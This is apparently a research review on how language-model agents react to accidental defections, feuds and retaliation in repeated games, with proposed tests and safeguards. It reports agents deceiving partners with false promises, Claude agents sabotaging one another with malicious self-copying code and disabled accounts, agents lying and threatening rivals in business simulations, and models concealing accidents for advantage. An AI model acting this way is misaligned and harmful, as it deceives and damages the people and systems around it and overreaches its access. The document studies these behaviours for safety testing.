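Messages helped honest agents because their next moves matched what they said. Deceptive agents used the same kinds of reassurance to keep their partners cooperating. They promised to cooperate in 1,261 rounds and broke 84% of those promises. Noise flipped a move they meant to be cooperative in only 25 of those rounds, so a partner that excused every broken promise as an accident would have been right about one time in forty.

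The wording of the agents' messages was a weak indicator of whether a defection was accidental. Tirapongprasert and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the 25 accidental defections from deliberate betrayals, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier that read the messages scored 0.65, and one that read the agents' private reasoning scored 0.50. One that used the model's internal activations scored 1.00, but a partner in the game cannot see those.

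A record of kept and broken promises is more useful than any single apology. Suppose that one partner in ten is deceptive, that deceivers break 84% of their promises, and that honest agents break 10% because of flipped moves. After one broken promise, the chance that the partner is a deceiver rises from 10% to 48%. After two in a row, it is 89%. An agent could therefore reasonably accept a first apology and refuse a second.

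This protects an agent only if it can withhold cooperation from the liar. In the two-player game, deceivers earned 1.69 points a round against neutral agents, less than neutral agents earned with each other. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also ran a four-player game in which agents either harvested apples or did the cleaning, which earned no points but kept the apples growing. Messages raised a lone deceiver's earnings among three benevolent agents from 3.76 to 7.13 points a round and lowered the others' earnings from 2.14 to 1.38. Deceivers promised to clean in 43% of the rounds in which they harvested, and the others could not stop cleaning for them without harming themselves.

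Other researchers have begun to distinguish between apologising and cooperating after a defection. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) includes one scenario in which a partner has apologised for a defection and another in which it has cooperated twice to rebuild trust. *From Apology to Action* (2026) examines whether agents cooperate after apologising and how their opponents respond. Both studies give agents a written history instead of a continuing game, so they can measure the first reply to an apology but not how long retaliation lasts.

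### One forced betrayal

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) caused a defection themselves to see how a much stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, would respond. They used a Cournot game, in which two firms choose how much to produce and a larger total lowers the price for both. Firms that cooperate each produce 3.75 units and earn 28.1 points, while firms that pursue only their own immediate profit each produce 5 units and earn 25 points.

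The agents had settled on an output of 3.75 when, in round 6, the researchers set one firm's output to 5.625, the most profitable defection. The other agent raised its output to 5. As a result, the defector lost 3.5 points instead of gaining 3.5, and the punisher earned only 0.1 points less than it would have with its most profitable reply. In round 7, the researchers cut the defector's output to 2.5, and the other agent went back to 3.75.

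Yao and colleagues call this cut an apology. It left the betrayer with 21.9 points that round instead of 28.1. An agent that defected by accident and then simply resumed cooperating would have offered much less, and we can't tell from this run whether the other agent would have forgiven it. The researchers also controlled the betrayer's moves, so it could not retaliate and no spiral was possible.

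The evidence comes from a single run. The description puts each reply in the same round as the move that prompted it, which is puzzling because the firms are supposed to choose simultaneously. The agents' instructions may also have influenced their replies. In the study's other game, the prompt for cooperative play told agents to punish a partner that exploited them.

### How reasoning can prolong a feud

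Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they choose a move. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) studies this reasoning in the model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The model played 250 games of 30 rounds without noise, 50 against each of five fixed strategies, and saw only the last ten rounds. The researchers cut off the reasoning after each sentence and measured which strategy the model attributed to its opponent and which move it was inclined to make.

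Against tit-for-tat, reasoning made the model play worse. The probability it gave to cooperation, the best move, fell from 71% before reasoning to 35% by the end. The model often recognised its opponent's strategy while reasoning. In 95% of the rounds where it finished with the wrong answer, it had held the right one earlier in its reasoning. In one such round, it considered tit-for-tat early on, then became preoccupied with the idea that its opponent was punishing or exploiting it, and defected.

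Reasoning also made models more likely to defect against constant cooperators, constant defectors and random players. Defection is the best reply to all three, so the extra defections looked like good play in those games.

The model's average probability of defecting against tit-for-tat rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 73% in the last ten. Tit-for-tat never defects first, so without noise the model must have started the mutual defection itself. Once both sides were defecting, the model increasingly took its opponent for a constant defector. *Tracking Representations* points out that this inference is not always faulty, because tit-for-tat and a constant defector look exactly the same over ten rounds of mutual defection.

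The model could test whether its opponent is playing tit-for-tat or always defecting by cooperating once and watching the reply. Against a constant defector, this loses 1 point. Against tit-for-tat, it can restore cooperation and gain about 3.6 points over the rest of the game, given the prompt's 70% chance of continuing. The test is worthwhile if the chance of facing tit-for-tat is above about 22%. But in the *Tracking Representations* games, the model expressed less doubt as the rounds went by, whether or not it was right, which made it less likely to try this test when it was most needed.

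### How the models compare with tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat punishes a defection, but it returns to cooperation as soon as its partner cooperates, even if it has just exploited that partner. Language models often punish defections without returning to cooperation in this way. This matters after an accidental defection because the agent that defected has just exploited a cooperator.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, measured both habits in tournaments with the reference payoffs. The first three rows of the table come from a tournament in which three models played each other, a Bayesian program and a random player. The last column gives an estimate of how long two copies of each agent would take to return to mutual cooperation after one accidental defection, if they responded only to the previous round and no further moves flipped.

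| Agent | Cooperates after being exploited | Cooperates after exploiting its partner | Cooperates after mutual defection | Rounds to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63% | 65% | 40% | 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47% | 32% | 16% | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 16% | 15% | 49 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (forgives 1/3) | 33% | 100% | 33% | 3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0% | 100% | 0% | never |

GPT-4o mini forgave more readily than generous tit-for-tat but would take four times as long to recover, because after defecting by accident it would usually keep defecting. Claude 3 Haiku would recover quickly, but it overlooked far more than a third of defections, which is the most a player can safely overlook in the reference game. These estimates are rough, since the models could also see earlier rounds and may have treated partners differently.

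Payne and Alloui-Cros introduced noise through a random player, which one tournament kept returning to the population, rather than by flipping moves. In that tournament, GPT-4o mini cooperated after 23% of the rounds in which its partner exploited it, compared with 16% in the comparable ordinary tournament. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 11% and 3%. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the models adapted to the noise. However, their population counts show six random players in total over the five phases of each tournament, so the tournament with the returning random player was hardly noisier than the ordinary one. They ran each tournament only once, so the differences may be due to chance or to the other players present.

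Newer models appear less forgiving in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), which tested 25 models without noise. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5% after its partner defected. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 62.8% and 0.4%. Affonso compares Claude with tit-for-tat and the Gemini 3 models with grim trigger, and argues that Claude's small amount of forgiveness prevents permanent feuds. Feuds would still end very slowly. An agent that forgives 4.5% of defections has an m of about 0.955, so one accident would lead to 22 defections on average, while a ten-round game has room for only ten if the two agents take turns defecting.

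The figures may also overstate how harshly the models would respond to an accidental defection. They include games against constant defectors and grim trigger, where most defections are part of a long run and forgiving them is pointless. A model could forgive every isolated defection and still have a low average for forgiveness.

Warning a model about accidental defections can make it more forgiving. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) paired GPT-4 with a partner that defected in the first round and then always cooperated. GPT-4 never cooperated again. When the researchers told it that the other player could make mistakes, it resumed cooperating in round 3. The Gemma agents received a similar warning but still fell into feuds.

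### Strategies written in advance

A language model can also write a complete strategy before the game for a program to follow. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, using 1,000-round matches in which noise flipped each player's move 10% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote 25 cooperative strategies under each of three prompts. One prompt described the game, another also asked the model to criticise and revise its strategy, and the third began with a real-world scenario such as a trade negotiation. The table gives the average payoff per round when cooperative strategies by the same model played each other.

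| Prompt | GPT-4o, no noise | GPT-4o, noise | Claude, no noise | Claude, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game description | 3.00 | 2.62 | 2.99 | 2.07 |
| With self-criticism | 2.99 | 2.61 | 2.86 | 2.05 |
| Real-world scenario | 2.82 | 2.74 | 2.64 | 2.51 |

At this noise level, two tit-for-tat agents average 2.25 in the long run, and two generous tit-for-tat agents that forgive a third of defections average 2.74. GPT-4o's strategies came close to the generous average, while Claude's did worse than plain tit-for-tat under the first two prompts. For both models, the real-world prompt produced the lowest payoffs without noise and the highest with it, so a test without noise would have favoured strategies that do worse under noise.

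Noise also tended to help strategies the models had written to be aggressive. In simulated evolution starting from equal numbers of aggressive, cooperative and neutral players, the aggressive strategies Claude wrote under the self-criticism prompt took over in 16% of populations without noise and 37% with it. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise hides aggression, because a partner can no longer be sure that a defection was deliberate.

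### Do these results apply to stronger models?

The rates measured in Gemma-3-12B are weak evidence of how often a stronger model would cooperate or forgive. Affonso found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and cooperation was more closely associated with a model's developer than with its size or generation. A result from one model may not even hold for its successor. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. In Google's Flash models, cooperation rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over successive versions.

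Some causes of the feuds depend less on the model's capability. No agent can honestly explain its own flipped move if it mistakes that move for a choice, and none can identify tit-for-tat from a record of only mutual defection. A stronger model might test its partner with a cooperative move or propose a fresh start sooner, but these experiments do not show whether it would.

Existing descriptions of language models' strategies do not establish how the models react to accidental defections. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, trained classifiers to recognise strategies such as tit-for-tat, partly on simulated games with 5% noise. They then applied the best classifier to noise-free games played by language models. Tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift and unconditional cooperation produce identical moves as long as both players cooperate,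 but they respond very differently to an accidental defection.

The strongest models in these studies date from early 2026, and developers have since released more capable ones. Affonso tested the strongest models only against fixed strategies, with one trial per combination of game and opponent. Even for Gemma, Tirapongprasert and colleagues report averages over whole games rather than the number of punishments that followed each flipped move, so their results do not give a measured m. None of these studies involved flipping a single move in a prisoner's dilemma between two of the stronger models and counting the punishments that followed.

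## What happens when agents at work take interference for sabotage?

Agents doing real work have no payoff table that defines defection. When an agent finds that somebody has undone its changes to a program, it has to work out who did it and why. In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, agents in this position quickly decided that others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them in return.

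Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in real use. Each run of the experiment used three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). A fourth machine held a Python backend, the part of an online service that users don't see. One agent had to convert the backend to Go, another to Rust and the third to TypeScript. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs with each model.

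These instructions lead to a collision even if no agent means any harm. Suppose the Rust agent finishes first and deploys its version. The Go agent, which doesn't know about any other agent, installs its own version, which removes the Rust one. The Rust agent finds its work gone and restores it. The Go agent then finds its own work gone, and both now have evidence that somebody keeps undoing their work.

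All the models Anthropic tested took such interference for deliberate obstruction. The agents guarded their own work and attacked the others' work by increasingly aggressive means. They shut down one another's programs, disabled accounts and released malicious code that copied itself. In the severity model's terms, g was above 1, and the agents' access rights were the main limit on severity. The agents also disguised some of their code as another agent's. With three agents present, this can lead the victim to punish an uninvolved agent.

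A countermeasure against that first, innocent replacement is a misfire, because it hits an agent that did not know there was anyone to obstruct. Once the agents had started to sabotage each other, their suspicions were correct, so later countermeasures were not misfires in that sense. Similarly, only the first punishment in a tit-for-tat feud responds to an unintended defection.

### How the conflicts ended

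Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all the agents agreed on a way to stop. In the remaining runs, the agents never settled the conflict.

Runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours, and 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models in the experiment, most runs ended by force or never settled, with dozens unresolved when time ran out. Anthropic suspects that these two models kept escalating because they repeatedly failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

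The four categories record only how a run ended, so a truce after two hours of sabotage counts the same as one after ten minutes. Mythos 5 sabotaged its rivals too. In some runs with Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, one agent won by locking out the others, then reversed the lockout and made peace. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can take forceful action sooner.

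The agents that got out of the conflict had recognised that the others were following different instructions and were not hostile. In many of these runs, they left written apologies among the project's files, removed their malicious code, explained what the conflict was about and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity. I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon." (A daemon is a program that runs in the background.) Messages also helped agents to start again in the prisoner's dilemma, but those agents could only say they were sorry, whereas here the other agents could check whether the malicious code had gone.

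Passivity also stops the fighting, but it leaves the backend to whichever agent persists longest. Some truces had a similar drawback. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest between their versions of the backend. In one, the Rust agent looked for performance measures that would favour Rust but seem neutral to the others. The Go and TypeScript agents eventually conceded, and so gave up what their own users had asked for.

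In TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* (2026), the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler suggests that two agents with overlapping tasks can clash simply because neither understands the other's intent or authority. The contest ended the clash but did not address who had authority. The users, or someone above them, had the right to choose the service's language, and a fast Rust program does not show what they would have chosen.

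### Errors about intent

The agents saw correctly that somebody had deliberately replaced their work, but they wrongly took the act as hostile. This differs from the slips and misreadings in the earlier games, since no move had flipped and the agents were right about what had been done.

Filtering out noise would not have caught this. Suppose an agent starts out 90% sure that any interference on its machine would be accidental, with a 9% chance that it would come from a colleague with different instructions and a 1% chance that it would come from a saboteur. In any given hour, an accident would undo the agent's work 5% of the time, while a colleague or a saboteur would do so 90% of the time. If the agent loses its work three hours in a row, the chance of an accident falls below 1%. But the chance of a saboteur only rises to 10%, because a colleague with different instructions explains the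 evidence equally well and was nine times as likely to begin with. An agent that had considered only accidents and sabotage would now be more than 98% sure of sabotage.

Seeing more interference does not help an agent tell a colleague from a saboteur. Asking the other agent about its instructions does, because a colleague has good reason to explain them and a saboteur has none that would stand up to checking. Retaliating first makes the two harder to tell apart, because a colleague under attack soon starts to act like a saboteur.

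Forgiveness would not have been enough either. The service could use only one of the three versions, so the agents' goals were incompatible. The rival would have tried again, as with the agents who disagreed about fairness in the work of Stastny and colleagues.

For the same reason, we can't tell from the experiment how agents that want the same thing would react to an accident. We also can't tell how much of the fighting came from the false belief and how much from the real conflict. Agents that understood each other from the start might still have fought. One Mythos Preview agent considered cutting off the others' access while noting that this could harm "real colleagues". A run in which the agents knew about each other beforehand would help settle this, but Anthropic does not report one.

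The three agents in each run were also copies of one model, and copies tend to act alike. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages, described in the same Anthropic article, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. Three copies that find their work undone will probably all jump to the same conclusion. In a mixed group, one agent might be slower to suspect sabotage, and one lenient agent can sometimes end a feud.

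### The spiral model of conflict

Political scientists have long studied such conflicts between states. Jervis (1976), in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, argued that when one state tries to make itself safer, others feel less safe, assume the worst and respond in kind, producing a spiral that nobody intended. According to CESRAN's *The Perceptions of Robert Jervis*, theorists who acknowledged misperceptions had tended to treat them as "random accidents", a view Jervis spent much of his career arguing against. The distinction matters for agents too, because random errors sometimes make a hostile act look friendly, while an agent that always assumes the worst errs only towards seeing hostility. Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, uses the word more broadly, for any conflict in which each side's hostile behaviour brings out more from the other. By that definition,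 the fight over the backend was a spiral even though the goals did conflict.

*Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses the prisoner's dilemma to show when states can avoid this outcome. Cooperation is more likely if a state loses little by being exploited and gains little by exploiting others. It also helps if defensive measures look different from offensive ones. Anthropic's experiment met none of these conditions. An agent either got its language or lost everything it had built, and locking the others out both protected its own work and blocked theirs.

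MIT OpenCourseWare course notes compare the spiral model with its opposite, the deterrence model. In both, a state wrongly expects its policy to make the other side comply. The state threatens an opponent that is acting out of fear in the spiral model, and makes concessions to one that is looking for weakness in the deterrence model. A policy that works in one situation can make the other worse, so a state that misjudges its opponent's motives is likely to choose the wrong policy.

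### Training agents to stand firm

Developers face much the same choice when they train agents. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes the goal as agents that others cannot exploit but that still avoid turf wars. Anderson wrote it for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation among AI systems.

Training agents to resist adversaries can make them behave worse. In Vending Bench Arena, where agents run competing simulated businesses, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to two kinds of training, one on business tasks and one meant to make Claude resistant to adversarial agents. When Anthropic left both out of the training for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. Because Anthropic removed both at once, we can't tell how much the resistance training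 contributed.

Training agents to defer to one another creates a different risk, that they will drop their user's task whenever a group wants something else. The agents that conceded the backend after losing a contest came close to doing this.

Anderson takes the turf war as a warning about overeagerness. As reinforcement learning pushes agents harder to complete their tasks, smaller and smaller mistakes may set off conflicts, even among agents that are supposed to cooperate. The agents in Anthropic's experiment did pursue their instructions to extremes, which supports the concern about overeagerness. But their goals were incompatible from the outset, so the experiment did not test whether small mistakes set off conflicts among cooperating agents. Mythos 5 also made peace far more often than the older models, so conflicts have not simply become harder to settle as models have improved.

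### Accidental escalation in simulated nuclear crises

Anthropic's experiment had a real conflict but no random errors. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had both. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both leaders announced an intention and chose an action, without seeing the other's choice. The action could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the side that acted more aggressively generally gained territory from the other.

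Accidents could push an action above the level a leader had chosen. Starting at the first nuclear option, an announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration, each action had a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of rising by one to three steps, depending on the model's own assessment of the risk of miscalculation. The side that had the accident learned that it was unintended, while the opponent saw only the more aggressive action.

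There were 46 accidents, affecting about 7% of all moves and 18 of the 21 games. Payne's prompts invited the models to consider telling the other side that a move had been an accident, but none ever did. Some reasoned that keeping quiet gave them an advantage. After one of its own accidents, GPT-5.2 reasoned that it now had a "'madman' window", because its opponent might believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably.

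The opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining what others do by their character instead of their circumstances. But both of the misjudgements Payne quotes concern Claude, which did mislead its opponents. An opponent that blamed Claude's character for an accident would have been right that Claude was misleading, even though it was wrong about that move. At the middle and upper levels of the scale, Claude went well beyond its announced intention in 60% to 70% of its moves. Accidents affected at most 15% of nuclear-level choices, so most of those jumps were probably deliberate.

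GPT-5.2 went well beyond its announcements in only about 10% of its moves, so a sudden jump was much more likely to be a mistake. A careful opponent would have given the benefit of the doubt to GPT-5.2 more readily than to Claude.

The simulation also made accidents look like broken promises. Each model saw a list of what its opponent had announced and done over the last five turns, with large jumps marked as major escalations. The most serious escalations stayed in its memory longer, losing about 15% of their weight each turn, so an accident could count against an honest leader for ten turns or more. Since nobody admitted to accidents, the opponent had no reason to discount them sooner.

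### Did the accidents start spirals?

Two of the three all-out nuclear wars in the tournament were accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in the other, and accidents raised both to the maximum. Neither was a retaliation spiral, because the games ended before the opponent could respond.

The LessWrong post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticises Payne for using only accidents that made actions more aggressive, and for including those accidents in the figures for how the models behaved. The first objection also matters for feuds, because a second accident can end a tit-for-tat feud, whereas no accident in Payne's games could calm a crisis.

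Payne argues that misread accidents produce escalation that neither side intended, but the evidence for this is indirect. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions. This figure does not separate accidents from deliberate moves, so it can't be used to estimate m. The rules also rewarded aggression, so a leader that refused to back down may have been trying to win. Unlike Anthropic's agents, none of the models made peace. In about 650 moves, none chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, and the mildest move any of them made was to return all forces to their starting positions.

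Recognising a spiral did not reliably stop the models from escalating. In one game, Claude suspected that both sides were mistaking defensive preparations for plans to attack, and it de-escalated. In another, it described the situation as "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" and then ordered several nuclear strikes, because backing down would show its rivals that pressure worked.

That argument comes from the deterrence model, and these games partly supported it. GPT-5.2 usually held back when there was no deadline, and it lost all four such games against the other models. Restraint worked better when both sides practised it. In a crisis over the loyalty of allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond the first nuclear option, although one of them was slowly losing territory. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini's game lasted 16 turns and reached threats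 to destroy cities.

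## How can misfiring be found and limited before agents are deployed?

A tester can use a forced defection test to find out how two agents react to an accident. The tester lets the agents settle into cooperation, overrides one agent's move so that it defects once, and then lets both choose freely again. The tester must log both the move each agent chose and the move the game carried out, because otherwise nobody can tell accidents from decisions.

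The tester should return control to the agent immediately after the forced move, which Yao and colleagues did not do. Near the end of their game, in round 9, an agent raised its output to 4.5 units without being forced to. If a forced defection comes just before a last round that the agents know about, the tester can't tell retaliation from this kind of opportunism. The tester can avoid this problem by hiding the length of the game.

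Agents also defect for reasons unrelated to the accident, so the tester needs matched games with no forced move. Suppose 200 games with a forced defection contain 340 later defections, and 200 matched games without one contain 40 over the same rounds. The accidents then led to about 300 retaliations, or 1.5 each. Counting the accident itself, the total is 2.5 defections per accident. This total equals 1/(1 − m), so m is 0.6.

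### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Rounds to recovery | Rounds from the accident to the start of the first ten rounds of unbroken mutual cooperation |
| Share of punishments that hit a cooperator | Punishments of agents that had not chosen to defect, divided by all punishments |
| Retaliation ratio, m | Punishments divided by accidents plus punishments (here 300/500) |
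| Payoff lost per accident | The pair's total payoff in matched games without an accident, minus its total with one |
| Loss to a persistent defector | What the agent would have earned by always defecting, minus what it earned |

This way of calculating m always gives a value below 1, however long a feud lasts. Two tit-for-tat agents have a true m of 1, but if the game stops five rounds after the forced defection, the tester counts five retaliations and estimates m as 5/6, or 0.83. After 100 rounds, the estimate is 0.99. An estimate that keeps rising as the games get longer is a sign that the feud is not dying out.

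A tester can count how many times an agent punishes a single defection by pairing it with a scripted partner that defects once and then always cooperates. Tit-for-tat punishes this partner once, hard tit-for-tat three times, and grim trigger until the game ends. Win-stay, lose-shift also keeps defecting against this partner, but two win-stay, lose-shift agents soon return to cooperation after an accidental defection, so the scripted test can't replace games between real agents.

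An average can hide a few games that go very badly. The 300 retaliations might all come from 10 of the 200 games, with 30 in each. The tester should also report how retaliations are spread across games and the share of games that never recover.

The share of punishments that hit a cooperator is easy to misread because it falls as feuds get longer. With an m of 0.6, about 120 of the 300 retaliations respond to the accident itself and hit an agent that meant to cooperate, so the share is 40%. The other 180 respond to earlier retaliations, which are real defections, and these make up more of the total in a longer feud. The measure is more useful in games that mix honest partners with cheats, where it shows how well an agent tells them apart.

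An agent that always cooperates has an m of zero and would do well on every accident test, yet a constant defector earns 5 points a round from it. Testers therefore also need to check how an agent fares against exploiters. They could start with the panel of 13 fixed opponents that Affonso used. It includes a constant defector and "suspicious tit-for-tat", which defects in the first round and then copies its partner, with much the same effect as a forced defection at the start of the game. The panel has no partner that defects every other round, the pattern that exploits tit-for-two-tats, so testers should add one.

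### Adding noise

The tester then repeats the games with random errors, raising the error rate from zero through, say, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 10%. Action noise (slips) and observation noise (misreadings) need separate runs because some strategies, such as contrite tit-for-tat, cope with slips but not with misreadings. The tester also needs to run slips with and without telling the agent that its move flipped.

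An agent can pass a noise-free test and still fail at 1% noise, because the test may never reach a situation in which either agent has to punish. Tit-for-tat, for example, passes at zero noise but fails in the long run at any level above it. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports another abrupt change once noise rises above zero, in an evolutionary model with four simple strategies. A constant defector can exploit the delay before retaliation only once if there are no errors, but can do so repeatedly at any positive error rate.

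Testers can miss the problem in short games even when they add noise. At 1% noise, a ten-round, two-player game has an 82% chance of containing no flipped moves.

Faults in working software are also less orderly than random flips. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, recommend deliberately making services unavailable, delaying responses and corrupting messages, then measuring whether the whole system contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers. They advise starting in an isolated environment with few agents and a limited range of actions. A forced defection test applies the same idea to a game.

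### Choosing partners

Developers should test each agent with copies of itself, agents from separate training runs and agents from other developers. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) points out that many results on the stability of learning agents assume that all the agents learn in similar ways, which is unrealistic. When agents sometimes make moves they didn't intend, contrite tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift each do well with copies of themselves but poorly with each other.

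If another organisation's agents are unavailable, a developer can build plausible stand-ins for testing. Reid and colleagues consider this less reliable than joint testing in a shared environment, because the results depend on the developer's guesses about how the other agents work.

### The same agent with a different prompt

Language-model agents need a further check, because their behaviour can depend on how a prompt presents the same information. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the reference payoffs, 30 times per condition. They gave agents the role of a strategic player who maximises long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit, and wrote this role as prose, a bulleted list or a table. In other runs, they described the game in neutral, moral or risk-related terms, or presented past rounds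 as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics.

The table below shows the largest percentage-point difference in cooperation between any two versions when copies of a model played each other. Differences in brackets were not statistically significant.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the role | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
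| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | (9.0) | 8.8 |
| Record of past rounds | 6.2 | (2.7) | (13.8) | (1.0) |

Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time when their role was written in prose and 23.0% when it was written as a bulleted list. Layout may not explain the whole difference, because the list also changed the wording slightly, making staying "strategic and competitive" a separate instruction.

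Tests against scripted partners understated how much the format of the role description affected cooperation for three of the four models. When the role was written as a list instead of prose, GPT-5.2's cooperation shifted by an average of 27 points against four fixed strategies, compared with 75 points against a copy of itself. DeepSeek was the exception, with a smaller shift against a copy of itself than against the fixed strategies.

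Ye and colleagues' program recorded a defection whenever it still could not read an agent's reply after one retry. This is a form of action noise, even though the researchers did not flip any moves, and the other agent may well retaliate. A tester should log such failures separately from defections the agents chose.

The language of the prompt can also matter. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, differences in how the models responded to the prompt's language accounted for 17% of the variation between conditions, more than the scale of the payoffs did on its own.

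*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) argues that stronger claims need stronger audits, and that claims used to guide policy or interventions need the strictest ones. A claim that an agent is ready for deployment deserves similar scrutiny, so the tester should repeat the forced defection test with several versions of the prompt and report the worst value of m as well as the average.

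### Safeguards a developer can add alone

Training with noise gives an agent practice in situations it would otherwise rarely meet. In the 2017 tournament of trained strategies, this training lowered scores slightly in noise-free games and raised them by more in noisy ones. Those strategies specialized in the prisoner's dilemma, so the result may not carry over to agents with broader tasks. Hammond and colleagues suggest changing training data or methods to make agents less vengeful, since carefully calibrated punishments would deter defection with less waste. They offer this as a direction for research and do not test it.

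A cap on severity stops escalation, and a cap on length prevents permanent punishment like grim trigger's. A low cap also removes deterrence, however. If two tit-for-tat agents may each punish only once every ten rounds, an accident leads to three defections, because the first punisher has no punishment left when its partner retaliates. But a constant defector gets 5 points in nine rounds out of ten and averages 4.6 points per round. An agent that reaches its limit should therefore stop dealing with the partner or call a person, instead of returning to cooperation indefinitely. This case for caps is only theoretical.

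Caps have some support from human institutions. Reid and colleagues cite Elinor Ostrom's work showing that people have sustained shared resources with monitoring, enforceable quotas and sanctions that increase in steps. Quotas would suit a problem Hammond and colleagues describe, in which agents respond to overuse of a resource by taking more themselves, because one limit would cover both the original overuse and the retaliation.

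Hammond and colleagues also propose that regulators could require a pause, or a return to earlier strategies, when a system crosses a set threshold. A pause alone would not end an echo between two tit-for-tat agents, because each would still copy the other's last move when play resumed. The system would also have to reset both agents to cooperation.

Requiring a second bad signal before punishing reduces mistaken punishment. In the earlier public-signal example, a bad signal follows cooperation 10% of the time and defection 90% of the time. If agents punish only when two independent signals are both bad, the false alarm rate falls from 10% to 1%, while the share of defections they catch falls from 90% to 81%. The loss needed to deter defection stays at 2.5 points, and the average payoff rises from 2.75 to about 2.98. Waiting for the second signal also delays punishment.

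A second signal does not help with slips, because both signals correctly show a defection. The calculation is theoretical and depends on the signals being independent. Asking another language model may not provide an independent signal. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

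Human approval can prevent mistaken sanctions that nobody can undo, such as deleting another agent's work. Reviewing every sanction is impractical. Two agents that play 10,000 rounds a day at 1% noise produce about 200 flipped moves, and a person who spent two minutes on each would need almost seven hours. Reid and colleagues recommend automatic rules for low-risk, reversible actions and human review for irreversible ones. They warn that tired reviewers begin to approve requests by reflex, and suggest inserting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

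Most of the evidence comes from general research on oversight and from cases outside retaliation games. Hammond and colleagues describe how an automated American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft in 2003, killing both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system but trusted its judgement. Hammond and colleagues also note that a threat may be believable only to the extent that a person cannot stop it, so developers may have a reason to leave people out of the decision.

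### Safeguards that need the partner's agreement

If agents can send each other explanations, one can report an accident before its partner retaliates. In a study by Tirapongprasert and colleagues, messages helped neutral agents return to cooperation but gave deceptive agents a way to excuse betrayal.

*From Apology to Action* tested what newer models do next. The researchers told one agent that it had defected while its partner, a copy of the same model, had cooperated. Both agents decided whether to apologise, saw each other's decision and message, and then chose one more move. The table shows how often each cooperated after the defector apologised.

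| Model | Agent that apologised | Its partner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

With GPT-5.5 and Gemini, an agent that apologised usually kept its side of the bargain, but its partner often punished it anyway. We can't tell whether the apologies increased cooperation, because the agents chose when to apologise. The prompt also told the defector that it had chosen to defect, so it had no accident to explain.

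Compensation could make an explanation useful even if the partner doubts it. In the reference game, when one agent defects against a cooperating partner, the partner loses 3 points and the defector gains 2. If the defector hands over 3 points, the partner is no worse off, and a deliberate cheat ends up with 2 points instead of the 3 it would have earned by cooperating. The partner can accept the points without deciding whether the defection was an accident.

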